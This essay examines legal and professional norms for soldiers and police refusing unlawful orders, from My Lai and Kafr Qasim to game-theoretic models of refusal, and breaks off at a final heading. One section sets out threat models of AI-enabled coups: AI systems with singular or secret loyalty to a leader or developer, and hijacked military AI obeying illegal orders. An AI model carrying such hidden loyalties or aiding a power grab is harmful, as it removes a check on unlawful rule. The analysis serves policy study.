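# Strengthening soldiers' and police officers' norms of refusing unlawful orders

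## Why rulers need enforcers, and why that need may shrink

Soldiers and police officers have to obey orders, but in many countries they also have to refuse some. The norm of refusing unlawful orders is the expectation, partly legal and partly professional, that they will not carry out an order that breaks the law or that the person giving it has no authority to give. Discussions of the norm usually start from war crimes, such as shooting prisoners, but the norm also matters at home, because anyone who wants to seize a state unlawfully, or stay in power after their lawful term ends, has so far needed armed people to obey them.

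A government's enforcers are the soldiers, police and other armed officials who carry out its orders by force. A power grab is an attempt to take or keep control of a state by unlawful means, whether by an outsider or by someone already in office. It fails if enough enforcers refuse to take part. Artificial intelligence may eventually remove this check, because machines that can do enforcers' work could let a ruler manage without them.

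### What one person cannot do alone

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of this dependence in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A tyrant's own strength doesn't reach far. Any power beyond that rests on what people believe about him, or on what they suppose other people believe. Money doesn't remove this dependence, since people work for a promised reward only if they already expect him to be able to pay it.

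Hume thought that governments depend on three beliefs: that the government serves the general interest, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. Teaching soldiers to refuse unlawful orders mostly affects the belief in a right to rule. It ties that belief to the law and the office, so that a soldier no longer owes obedience when the officeholder exceeds their authority.

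A ruler who wants to shut a parliament that is about to remove him depends on many people, and the order can stall with any of them. Somebody has to draft the decree. A defence minister or chief of staff has to pass it on, and a brigade commander has to turn it into instructions with units, times and places. Other people have to fuel the trucks, issue the ammunition and keep the radios working. Then hundreds of soldiers have to stand in the doorways and stop the members getting in, police have to arrest the ones who won't go home, and guards have to hold them. The next morning the ruler needs judges, tax officials, broadcasters and power-station staff to turn up for work as usual.

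Rulers still need enforcers after they take power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described a case from Ghana to the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers took power there in a coup, but dissatisfaction was so widespread that they ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government.

Some coups, though, have needed very few soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives examples: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops deposed Christophe Soglo in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

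Ten soldiers cannot hold down a country, but they can win a coup if everyone else with a gun stays put. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He found that success was closely associated with the plotters' ability to make their victory look inevitable. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best move depends on what he expects the others to do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will work, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. So plotters seize the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, and if nobody contradicts the broadcast, the claim starts to come true. Davidson gives the example of a plotter with a tenth of the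 army who beats a government that most of the army prefers, because the soldiers who prefer it don't know how many others do too.

A power grab therefore needs a small number of people to act and a much larger number to stand by. This limits what a norm of refusal can achieve. A soldier who refuses to join the plotters leaves them with one fewer participant, but if he then stays in his barracks, he still helps them by not resisting.

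### Coups from outside, takeovers from within

How much refusal can achieve depends a lot on who gives the order. In a military coup, members of the armed forces, most often senior officers, use troops to overthrow the government. An enforcer who refuses to take part has the lawful government on his side, even if the plotter is his own general. The country needs him to be loyal to the government over his immediate superior, and perhaps to be willing to act against the plotters.

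The other kind of power grab starts in the president's or prime minister's office. Political scientists call it an executive coup, a self-coup or, in Spanish, an *autogolpe*. A leader who came to power legitimately fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the laws to concentrate power in his own hands. Eventually the old legal order is gone, though it is hard to say exactly when it ended. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but, in most observers' view, had become an authoritarian state by 2020.

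Soldiers have little to do with most of that process. They get no order that they could refuse when a leader packs a court or rewrites an electoral law, and many of the individual steps may be legal. Leaders need enforcers when they want to use force against people who resist, as South Korea's president did in December 2024 when he sent troops to parliament. The order then comes through the ordinary chain of command from the troops' legal commander, probably with a legal justification, so a conscientious officer has good reason to hesitate before disobeying it.

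Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt one, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be. Davidson thinks an American president would, for the same reason, find it very hard to get active military help with an executive coup. He considers executive coups rare, but thinks they do happen. If he is right, the norm of refusing unlawful orders matters most in established democracies in the harder case, where the order comes from the lawful commander.

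### The forms refusal takes

Refusal is any withholding of obedience, and much of it looks nothing like a soldier throwing down his rifle. Suppose the order is to clear a crowd from the square in front of parliament:

- Open refusal: a captain tells his colonel that his company will not do it.
- Delay: a convoy commander insists on having the order in writing and waits two hours for it.
- Weak execution: police form their line as instructed and leave a gap wide enough for members of parliament to walk through.
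- Absence: a reservist whose unit is assembling that night phones in sick.
- Reporting: a staff officer sends a copy of the order to a judge or a member of parliament.

Defection goes further. The enforcer leaves the force or joins the ruler's opponents: a platoon crosses the square and stands with the crowd.

These acts differ in how much the person risks and in what others learn from them. The convoy commander can say that he was being careful, and the reservist that he had a fever. Those excuses keep them fairly safe, but they also keep the next unit from learning that anyone refused. The captain has risked his career and possibly his freedom, but other captains now know that somebody said no. On Singh's account of coups, that knowledge can matter more than the loss of one company. Reporting is an odd case, since a staff officer can send the order to a judge and then carry it out anyway.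 It belongs on the list because the ruler wanted his silence and didn't get it.

### Machines that do the enforcers' work

The political theorist Hannah Arendt observed that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and its informers. She thought that only robot soldiers could end rulers' dependence on other people, by allowing "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased" (quoted at the opening of the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013).

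Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed the idea into a detailed argument in April 2025. In their account, even a dictator has to share power with the people he relies on to staff the military, run the government and work in the economy. Sufficiently advanced AI would remove that need. Instead of having to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, a leader could replace them with systems that obey only him, a property that Forethought calls singular loyalty.

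They expect militaries to be cautious about this and governments to face pressure to make the machines follow the law, but they worry it could happen anyway. Armies will automate because their rivals do. The head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that the machines obey him. Specifying when a machine should refuse is hard, and officers may not trust a machine to judge. In one of their scenarios, a military in a standoff with a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers and trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out.

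A leader wouldn't need to replace the whole army with robots. If a few battalions were enough for past coups, a few battalions of robots might be enough for a future one, as long as nobody else intervened. Davidson told Filan that secret loyalty from 10 percent of the machines would be enough for a plotter if the other 90 percent were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

The paper describes other routes. A developer could secretly make the systems he supplies loyal to himself. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over the army's existing machines. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could design and build its own force in secret, with no workforce to expose it. In all of these cases, human soldiers would have no order to refuse. After the takeover, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their power, and the new ruler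 could eventually replace the allies who had helped him.

The argument assumes a great deal, as its authors acknowledge. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace a human soldier. Singular loyalty also requires governments and armies to deploy these systems in important roles without building in a reliable refusal of illegal orders. The authors don't assume that one company leads the field, or that the state is a democracy. In April 2025 they described the necessary capabilities as far beyond those of existing AI, but added that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. Such forecasts have a poor record, however. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) reported a prediction that robot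 soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years".

For enforcers, the assumption about robots probably matters most, since software can list people to arrest but someone still has to arrest them. Even so, Forethought argues that loyal systems in the civil government could help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents without any military robots. That would already reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

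Roger Berkowitz, writing for the Hannah Arendt Center, objects to the idea that a tyrant could rule alone by push button, since somebody must build, program and maintain the drones. But he largely answers his own objection by noting that a programmer or an electrician can justify doing his job under such a regime much more easily than a soldier or a secret policeman can. This seems right, and it suggests that the people a ruler still needs will be further from the violence and less likely to see anything to refuse.

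Another objection is that whoever seizes power this way has to trust the AI to hand over that power, and can't easily use humans to keep the AI in check. A reader raised this in reply to *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the argument on the forum LessWrong. A prudent plotter might therefore keep human enforcers. This offers little reassurance, because a plotter who wrongly trusts the AI may find out only after the coup has succeeded.

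### The transition, and what people can still do in it

The transition from an army of people to an army of machines is the period when machines can do some of the enforcers' work but rulers still need many people. Measures aimed at people can only matter during this period. A soldier's readiness to refuse matters because of what he would otherwise have done, so if the order to fire goes to a drone, his training and oath make no difference.

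Rulers could stop needing soldiers to take part in a power grab well before machines replace every soldier. Once machines can do the work of the few people who carry it out, everyone else need only stand by, and a soldier who refuses to take part no longer gets in the ruler's way. Stopping the power grab would then take active resistance, which asks much more of people than refusal does.

Rules about machines could prolong the period in which rulers need human enforcers. Forethought researchers want military AI to refuse illegal orders. They also suggest, more tentatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic insurrection to the human army. While such a ban held, human soldiers' attitudes would matter as much as ever. But the researchers also expect that some governments may automate specifically to replace employees with more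 loyal systems, and a ruler whose enforcers have become readier to refuse has more reason to try this.

States have several ways to make enforcers readier to refuse. The law can require them to disobey certain orders and excuse them when they do. Training can teach them to recognise such orders before they face one under pressure. Oaths and professional norms can establish that they owe their duty to the constitution or the public, not to the person in office. Procedures and protections for people who object or report can guard them against punishment or damage to their careers.

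These measures matter if they make a power grab during the transition hard or risky enough to deter a leader or defeat his attempt. They could force him to win over more people, prepare for longer, or accept a higher risk of prison.

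## Which orders the law says must be refused

The law comes first among these measures because training and oaths mostly pass on what it already requires. In most countries, soldiers must refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, meaning those whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary sense. For all other orders, the rules favour obedience.

In the United States, for example, soldiers are subject to a statute, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and to the Manual for Courts-Martial, in which the president sets out how military courts apply the Code.

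### What an American soldier has to work out

Suppose a captain's colonel calls and tells her to take her company to the state election office and keep everybody out. She first has to know whether this is an order. Under the Manual, an order is a specific instruction to do something or not to do it, and a reminder to do one's duty doesn't qualify. Superiors who want something terrible done can be vague about it. At My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American troops killed hundreds of civilians in March 1968, Lieutenant William Calley left a private guarding several dozen villagers and told him, "You know what to do". According to the appeal opinion in the ICRC's *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, a Red Cross teaching file, the private didn't realise that Calley wanted the villagers dead until Calley came back and asked why they weren't dead.

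The colonel must also have the authority to give the order, and the order must relate to military duty and not violate the captain's legal rights. This order easily meets these requirements because guarding buildings is ordinary military work. If she refuses, she risks a charge under Article 90 of the Code, which covers wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer and carries a maximum penalty of death in wartime. According to Lawfare, that charge applies only if the colonel directed the order at her specifically. Article 92 covers general orders and regulations, along with other lawful orders.

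The law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless somebody shows otherwise, and the Manual says that such an order is disobeyed "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. At a court-martial the captain could argue that the colonel's order was illegal, but the military judge would decide the point as a question of law. If the judge found the order lawful, the captain's sincere belief that it was illegal would not be a defense.

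In the 1990s, Army medic Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was unconstitutional. The judge at his court-martial ruled the order lawful, told the panel (the military equivalent of a jury) to treat it as lawful, and set part of the dispute aside as a political question that courts don't decide. New challenged those rulings before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which upheld his conviction. Courts might respond the same way to a soldier who refused, on constitutional grounds, to help with a power grab.

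### Calley and the person of ordinary sense

Finally, the captain must decide whether the order is so plainly illegal that she would be guilty for obeying it. The leading American case is Calley's. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975), a court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 villagers and sentenced him to life, and the commanding general of Fort Benning cut the sentence to twenty years.

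Calley's main defence was that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone in the village. Medina denied it. The trial judge told the panel that an order to kill unresisting people in the Army's custody would be illegal whoever gave it. But the law excuses a subordinate who obeys an illegal order unless he knew it was illegal or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances.

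On appeal, Calley's lawyers asked for a more lenient test, under which a soldier would lose the defense of obeying orders only if the illegality was obvious to a person of "the commonest understanding". Otherwise, they argued, a slow-witted soldier had to choose between a possible death sentence for disobeying and an equally serious punishment for obeying. The court agreed that soldiers in combat cannot be expected to make refined legal judgments, or be punished for guessing wrong where there is considerable disagreement. But killing a prisoner had been murder under settled law for a hundred years, so Calley would have failed either test. Chief Judge Darden dissented in *United States v. Calley* because he thought the standard was too strict for combat, partly because it punishes people whose training has made them eager to comply.

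Darden's worry is fair, but some men at My Lai who had been through the same Army didn't comply. As the villagers stood in an irrigation ditch, Private James Dursi refused Calley's order to shoot, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun.

The court's concession about disagreement matters more for power grabs than the conviction does. Put together with the presumption of lawfulness, it leaves an American soldier facing roughly these outcomes:

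| The order turns out to be | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | An offence, however sincere the refusal |
| Unlawful, but not plainly so | The law excuses him, unless he actually knew | No offence, if a judge later agrees |
| Manifestly unlawful | Guilty of whatever crime he committed | No offence |

A soldier who isn't sure whether an order is lawful is legally safe if he obeys it, provided it isn't manifestly unlawful. If he refuses, he is safe only if the order is in fact unlawful and a judge later confirms it.

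In *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (2026), the retired Army lawyer Dan Maurer points out that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and does not make it a crime to fail to disobey one. Army doctrine and professional norms require soldiers to refuse such orders, but criminal law punishes only the act that follows from obeying. Whether an order was "manifestly" unlawful therefore matters mainly when a soldier who has already obeyed it offers the order as an excuse.

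### The black flag

Israel's version of the test comes from the Kafr Qasim massacre of 29 October 1956, the eve of the Sinai war. That day, Colonel Issachar Shadmi brought the nightly curfew on a group of Arab villages inside Israel forward to five in the afternoon. Many villagers were out at work and didn't know about the change. Major Shmuel Malinki of the Border Police told his officers to shoot anyone who came home late. At Kafr Qasim, Lieutenant Gavriel Dahan's men stopped people as they returned and killed them. Counts of the dead range from 47 to 49.

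Nimrod Lampert, a 22-year-old lieutenant posted at nearby Kafr Bara, told his men to spare the latecomers. At Jaljulya, Binyamin Kol fired in the air and shouted at the returning workers to go home fast. As a boy in Germany, he had escaped the Kristallnacht pogrom because a policeman shouted much the same thing at him. CounterPunch (2008) reported the stories, which both men told the newspaper Haaretz half a century later. When Dahan claimed he'd had no choice, the court counted the restraint of other commanders against him.

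*Kufr Qassem*, by the legal scholar Leora Bilsky, recounts Malinki's testimony that he asked Shadmi about a civilian who came home without knowing about the curfew. Malinki said Shadmi answered that he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added an Arabic phrase for the dead. Shadmi disputed this, and an early commission of inquiry believed Shadmi. US Army doctrine advises a soldier who doubts an order to ask the superior for clarification. By his own account, Malinki did that, got a brutally clear answer, and passed it on.

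The presiding judge, Binyamin Halevi, wrote that manifest illegality must "wave like a black flag over the given order". He excluded illegality that is merely formal, obscure, or detectable only by legal scholars. A soldier's duty to obey ends only when the illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", provided that the eye isn't blind or the heart corrupt, and a soldier who obeys such an order is criminally liable. The proviso matters because a test that relies on the heart works badly on soldiers who have learned to see the victims as enemies. Bilsky notes that soldiers repeatedly testified about how hard they found it to tell an Arab citizen from an infiltrator.

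The court convicted eight of the eleven defendants and sentenced them to between seven and seventeen years in prison. Time's *Israel Day of Atonement* reported that it spared them life sentences mainly because none of them had initiated the order. After appeals, pardons and remissions, all eight were free by November 1959. Dahan later became head of Arab affairs in the town of Ramle. Lampert, who had disobeyed, got threatening phone calls for two years.

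### Germany and the International Criminal Court

Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act distinguishes orders a soldier may ignore from orders he must refuse. He has not disobeyed if he ignores an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. If he mistakes a proper order for one of these, the mistake excuses him only if he couldn't have avoided it and nobody could reasonably expect him to use legal remedies instead. He must not carry out an order that would make him commit a criminal offence. If he does, he is guilty only if he realised that it was an offence or if that was obvious from what he knew.

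The German duty to refuse covers every order to commit a crime, even if the crime isn't obvious, although guilt for obeying still depends on how obvious it was. The clause on official purposes could matter more in a power grab, because an order that serves only to keep a politician in office arguably has no official purpose. Anyone who refused on that ground would still risk misjudging the politician's motives.

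Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets out when someone on trial for a crime under the treaty may plead that he was following orders, but it creates no duty to refuse orders. He must have been legally obliged to obey and not have known that the order was unlawful, and the order must not have been manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, while for war crimes the judges decide. The court has no jurisdiction over a coup as such, so Article 33 would most likely not apply to a soldier who shut down his country's parliament without killing or persecuting anyone. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty.

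### Rules for the police

Police officers will often get unlawful orders before soldiers do, and the international rules for police are in some ways stricter. None of these rules is a treaty, so their force depends on each country's own law.

Under the UN Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, officers may use force only when strictly necessary. They must oppose violations of the law and of the Code as best they can, and report them to their superiors or, where necessary, to an outside body. No order or emergency can justify torture. The Code also applies to soldiers who exercise police powers, such as troops a president sends to control a crowd.

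The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow officers to fire at people only in narrow circumstances, chiefly against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, even in a public emergency. Governments must not punish officers who refuse an order to use force in breach of the principles. An officer who obeys an order that results in death or serious injury cannot use superior orders as a defence if he knew the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse. This test is more forgiving than the one in Calley's case, since an officer who should have known the order was unlawful, but didn't, may still have the defence.

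The Council of Europe's European Code of Police Ethics (2001) goes furthest, requiring police always to verify that what they are about to do is lawful. They must also refuse to carry out clearly illegal orders and report them, without fear of sanction. On paper, a European police officer has to check that an order is lawful, whereas an American soldier may start by presuming that it is. The duty to check suits police work because an arrest needs a legal ground that the officer can name, and the officer usually has time to ask what it is. An officer ordered to arrest the leader of the opposition would already need to know the legal ground to do the job properly.

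### Orders with a legal reason attached

Judges developed the manifest standard in cases about killing, and it works best when the act itself is visibly wrong. Kafr Qasim also involved an unlawful curfew order. According to the Israeli archival institute Akevot, Halevi found that the curfew had no legal basis. Under the emergency regulations only the Military Governor could impose one, and Shadmi had changed the hours by word of mouth. Halevi's test didn't require soldiers to notice that an official had exceeded his powers. A separate court later convicted Shadmi of abusing his authority and fined him ten cents.

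Many of the orders in a power grab look more like the curfew than like the shooting. They come from someone who holds a real office and has stretched its powers, often with a document to back them. Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and sociology at Princeton, uses the term "autocratic legalism" for the way some elected leaders dismantle a constitutional system through legal change. In Hungary, her best-known case, Viktor Orbán's party won a little over half the vote in 2010 but two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. It enlarged the constitutional court, forced older judges out by lowering their retirement age, and changed the electoral rules. Many of these measures have a rough counterpart in some respectable democracy, and the damage came from combining them. In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) compares such measures to the seams a welder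 lays into a warship's hull, where someone watching sees nothing unusual until the ship is finished.

A president could offer a legal argument even for an order that sounds monstrous. In a 2024 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering SEAL Team 6, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. The legal scholar Ghiotto (2025) considers how a president might defend that order. He could claim that his own constitutional authority covers it, or that Congress had delegated the power to him. Ghiotto argues that either claim would give the order a "gloss of lawfulness" that troops currently lack the tools to see through. His view may be too pessimistic about the killing, which most people would still recognise as murder. It is more convincing about the other order he mentions, to seize the structures of government so that the president can stay in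 power.

In 2025, the American armed forces attacked at least 35 vessels that the government accused of carrying drugs. Riebling (2025) reports in *Refusing Illegal Military Orders* that the Justice Department produced an opinion defending the strikes, while Maurer writes that most expert commentators judged them illegal. Maurer finds nothing in the Manual's account of a superior's orders that would show a drone operator that an order to carry out such a strike was unlawful. By contrast, he thinks a reported order to kill the survivors of one strike was plainly illegal, if anyone gave it.

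Maurer also suspects, based on his own service rather than any study, that soldiers question an order less when it comes from high above them, when the task is routine, and when they trust the person giving it. A sitting president who wants to keep power already has the rank and can choose to order routine tasks.

Requiring soldiers to refuse any order they believe to be unconstitutional would lower the bar for refusal. Shulkitas objects that officers who refused every lawful order they thought corrosive would be placing their own judgment above the elected government's. Coup plotters also claim to be saving the constitution. Turkey's generals, for example, said they were rescuing the republic when they overthrew its government in 1980.

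Maurer makes a more modest proposal, that Congress define unlawful orders in statute to include those that exceed the giver's constitutional authority or violate the separation of powers. Failing to disobey such an order would become a form of dereliction of duty, so obeying would no longer automatically be the safe choice. He would keep the presumption of lawfulness, though, and he doesn't expect President Trump to sign such a law. The definition would help courts reviewing an order afterward more than soldiers deciding on the spot whether to obey it.

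### Three orders on one night

Take a president who has lost an election, declares a state of emergency, and sends orders to the troops and police in the capital.

Some soldiers and police officers are ordered to shoot unarmed protesters. American doctrine, Israeli and German law and the European police code all clearly require them to refuse, even in an emergency. The Rome Statute creates no such duty, but under Article 33 a soldier who fired could not plead superior orders if the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. Soldiers and officers don't need to decide who won a disputed election, because killing people who threaten nobody is illegal whoever is president. But the order may be less explicit. A soldier may be told that there are armed men in the crowd, or that he must restore order by whatever means necessary. After the My Lai massacre, witnesses disagreed about whether Captain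 Medina had told his company to kill civilians. When an order is unclear, the soldier's duty depends on what he can see for himself when he arrives.

Another unit is ordered to clear the parliament building on the ground that the emergency has suspended parliament's sitting. The soldiers can tell very little from the act itself, since they would do the same things after a bomb threat. If the order is unlawful, it is because of the constitution. In France, parliament is entitled to sit while the president is using his emergency powers under Article 16, and he can't dissolve the National Assembly during that time. In Germany it is a specific crime to coerce parliament by force, so a soldier who knows that has a fairly strong reason to refuse. The US Constitution lets a president adjourn Congress only when the two houses disagree about when to adjourn. That power is narrow, but a lawyer willing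 to defend the order could try to rely on it.

Most soldiers know none of this, and a court might well excuse those who obeyed. A soldier at the door probably has a duty to refuse, but it is very hard to be sure of. It can become clearer during the night that the order is unlawful, if members show their passes, the speaker reads out a vote ending the emergency, or a judge rules. South Korean troops received an order of this kind in December 2024, and legislators there later took up a bill on refusing orders.

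A third unit is ordered to guard the warehouse where the ballots are stored. Its soldiers have no duty to refuse, and refusing would probably be an offence. Guard duty is ordinary work for soldiers, and after a disputed election the country might need a neutral guard on the ballots. American law makes it a crime for an officer to station troops where an election is being held, but a warehouse may not be such a place once the polls have closed. A soldier with doubts can put them in writing, which is roughly what Shulkitas proposes under the name "deliberative friction". The order the guards must refuse comes later, when the commander tells them to turn away election officials who have a court order, or to load the boxes onto a truck. By then they have been guarding the warehouse for two days, and the job feels routine.

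## How individual refusals add up to a failed power grab

An officer can be sure that an order is illegal and still carry it out, because being right won't protect her if the president's power grab succeeds. She has to guess who will end up in charge, which depends partly on what other officers do. A simple model helps separate these considerations. Its numbers are made up to illustrate whether each measure makes her more or less likely to refuse, not to estimate how many real officers would.

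### One officer's decision

Suppose she thinks the power grab will succeed with probability s. If she obeys, she suffers a moral loss m whatever happens, because she has done something she believes is wrong. If the grab then fails, she also faces a penalty L, such as a prison sentence. If she refuses and the grab succeeds, the new regime punishes her with P. If she refuses and it fails, she may still suffer a loss F, since a court could find that the order was lawful, or her superiors could quietly end her career.

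| | The grab succeeds | The grab fails |
|---|---|---|
| She obeys | m | m + L |
| She refuses | P | F |

On average, obeying costs her m + (1 − s)L and refusing costs her sP + (1 − s)F. She refuses when refusing is cheaper:

sP + (1 − s)F < m + (1 − s)L

Moving everything that contains s to the left gives

s < (m + L − F) / (P + L − F)

as long as P + L is larger than F. The right-hand side is her refusal threshold, the chance of success below which she refuses. With m = 1, L = 6, F = 2 and P = 10, it is 5/14, or about 0.36. She refuses if she gives the grab less than a 36 percent chance, and otherwise she obeys.

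| Change to the starting numbers | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| m rises from 1 to 3 | 0.50 |
| L rises from 6 to 10 | 0.50 |
| F falls from 2 to 0 | 0.44 |
| P rises from 10 to 20 | 0.21 |

Training, oaths and professional norms raise m, because they make obeying feel worse. The prospect of a trial raises L, and legal protection for people who object lowers F. No law lowers P, because a ruler who has just overthrown the constitution won't feel bound by a statute protecting those who defied him. He can also raise P as he likes. If he doubled it to 20, even the officer with m = 3 would have a threshold of only 0.29, lower than the one she had before her training.

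Only the difference between L and F matters in the formula, so lowering the penalty for refusing by two points has the same effect as raising the penalty for obeying by two points. Protecting objectors may still be the better option, because the formula leaves out that the threat of prison gives an officer who has already obeyed a reason to make sure the power grab succeeds.

American law often leaves L close to zero, since it usually excuses soldiers who obey an order that isn't plainly unlawful. With L = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is −1/8. A probability can't be below zero, so the officer obeys even if she is certain that the grab will fail. She would consider refusing only if her moral cost were above 2, which is what she loses by refusing even when the grab fails. An officer whose moral cost exceeds P refuses even when the grab is certain to succeed.

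Real officers also have options between obeying and refusing, such as phoning in sick. Suppose this carries no moral burden and a penalty of 3 if the grab succeeds and 1 if it fails. With the starting numbers, phoning in sick is always better for the officer than open refusal, and better than obeying whenever the grab's chance of success is below 75 percent. So the plotters can lose an officer with a believable excuse much more easily than the threshold of 0.36 suggests.

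### Waiting for somebody else to go first

The officer has to estimate s from what she sees, especially from what her colleagues do. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions like hers, in which what a person stands to lose by acting depends on how many others act. He gave each person a threshold, meaning the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Here, an officer's threshold is the number of refusals it takes to bring her estimate of s below 0.36.

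In a hypothetical group of ten officers, all have received the order and can see what the others do. Each refuses after seeing a certain number of refusals, and this threshold is different for each officer, from 0 to 9. The officer with threshold 0 refuses first, which is enough for the officer with threshold 1. Two refusals are enough for the next officer, and so on until all ten have refused. If the second officer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first officer would refuse, because nobody else would act after seeing a single refusal.

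Granovetter compared two crowds of 100 potential rioters that differed by one person. He imagined newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lunatic break a window. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. An army that carried out an illegal order might have refused en masse if one more major had hesitated, and an army that refused may not have been unusually principled.

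The same reasoning works for larger groups. If 20 percent of officers have refused, and 35 percent have thresholds of 20 percent or less, then 35 percent will be refusing in the next round. Refusals stop spreading when the two figures match. Raising the average officer's willingness to refuse may therefore achieve nothing if it leaves a gap near the bottom of the distribution, with no one willing to be the second or third to refuse. A defence ministry can't know where the gaps are, which seems to me a reason to train the whole force rather than a few specialists.

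The spread of refusals also depends on people knowing that others have refused, since each person has some number of refusals they need to know of before they will refuse too. A captain's refusal over an open radio channel counts towards that number for everyone listening, while a private refusal to his colonel counts only for the colonel.

### Ten units, of which the ruler needs seven

Suppose the ruler sends orders to ten units and needs at least seven to obey, so the power grab succeeds if no more than three refuse. If each unit refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success is the sum, for k from 0 to 3, of C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k units out of ten. The last column of the table shows what happens if the units all act the same way, so that all ten refuse with probability p and otherwise none does.

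| Chance that a unit refuses (p) | Grab succeeds, units decide independently | Grab succeeds, units all act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If the units decide independently, the ruler can easily withstand a little disobedience. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers his chance of success by 11 percentage points, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by 27. Partial automation matters because it could reduce the number of units he needs, which would improve his chance in every row of the table.

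The officers can make this calculation too. Suppose each unit does what its commander decides and every commander has the starting threshold of 0.36. If the commanders expect each other to refuse with probability 0.3, they estimate the grab's chance of success at 0.65, so they all obey. If they expect 0.5, they estimate it at 0.17, so they all refuse. Their consciences and the law are the same in both cases, but each expectation leads to behaviour even further in the direction they expected.

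The tipping point is an expected refusal rate of about 41 percent. (The formula holds s fixed whatever the officer does, but an officer who commands one unit in ten affects the odds herself. Accounting for that lowers the tipping point to about 39 percent.) Raising m to 3 lowers it from 41 percent to just over 35. Training therefore reduces how confident an officer must be that her colleagues will refuse, though she still needs considerable confidence.

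In practice, units don't decide independently. Their commanders listen to the same radio stations and phone the same classmates from the academy, and the ruler will choose units he thinks are likely to obey. The last column shows the extreme case, in which shared information leads all units to make the same decision. This hurts the ruler when few officers would refuse, because a 10 percent chance that every unit refuses is worse for him than a separate 10 percent chance for each of ten units. When many would refuse, it raises his chance of success from 0.17 to 0.50, because one piece of news that makes the power grab look unstoppable can lead every unit to obey.

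Real news usually has a less complete effect, such as shifting every unit's p at once. If a court ruling read out on the radio raised p from 0.1 to 0.5, the power grab's chance of success would fall from 0.99 to 0.17, even though each unit would still decide for itself.

### Why the same officers can go either way

A model with two self-fulfilling outcomes doesn't determine which one will happen. Economists can choose between them using a global game, in which each person gets a slightly different private impression of how strong the government is. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies this method to coups. In its model, someone joins a coup if its chance of success is above k/(b + k), where b is the gain from joining a coup that succeeds and k is the loss from joining one that fails. The officer's formula has the same form, with b = P − m as her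 gain from obeying a power grab that succeeds and k = m + L − F as her loss from obeying one that fails.

When the private impressions are almost exact, only one outcome is possible. Everybody joins if the share of people the coup needs is below b/(b + k), and otherwise nobody does. For officers with a threshold of 0.36, that cutoff is 64 percent, so a ruler who needs six units out of ten would succeed and one who needs seven would fail. Raising the threshold to 0.50 lowers the cutoff to 50 percent, and the ruler who needs six would fail too.

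I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, because it assumes a very large number of participants and almost perfect information, and Baker and colleagues report that laboratory experiments give only limited support to predictions of this kind. Still, it suggests that raising officers' threshold defeats power grabs that need many people and does much less against those that need only a few.

### Fighting over what officers expect

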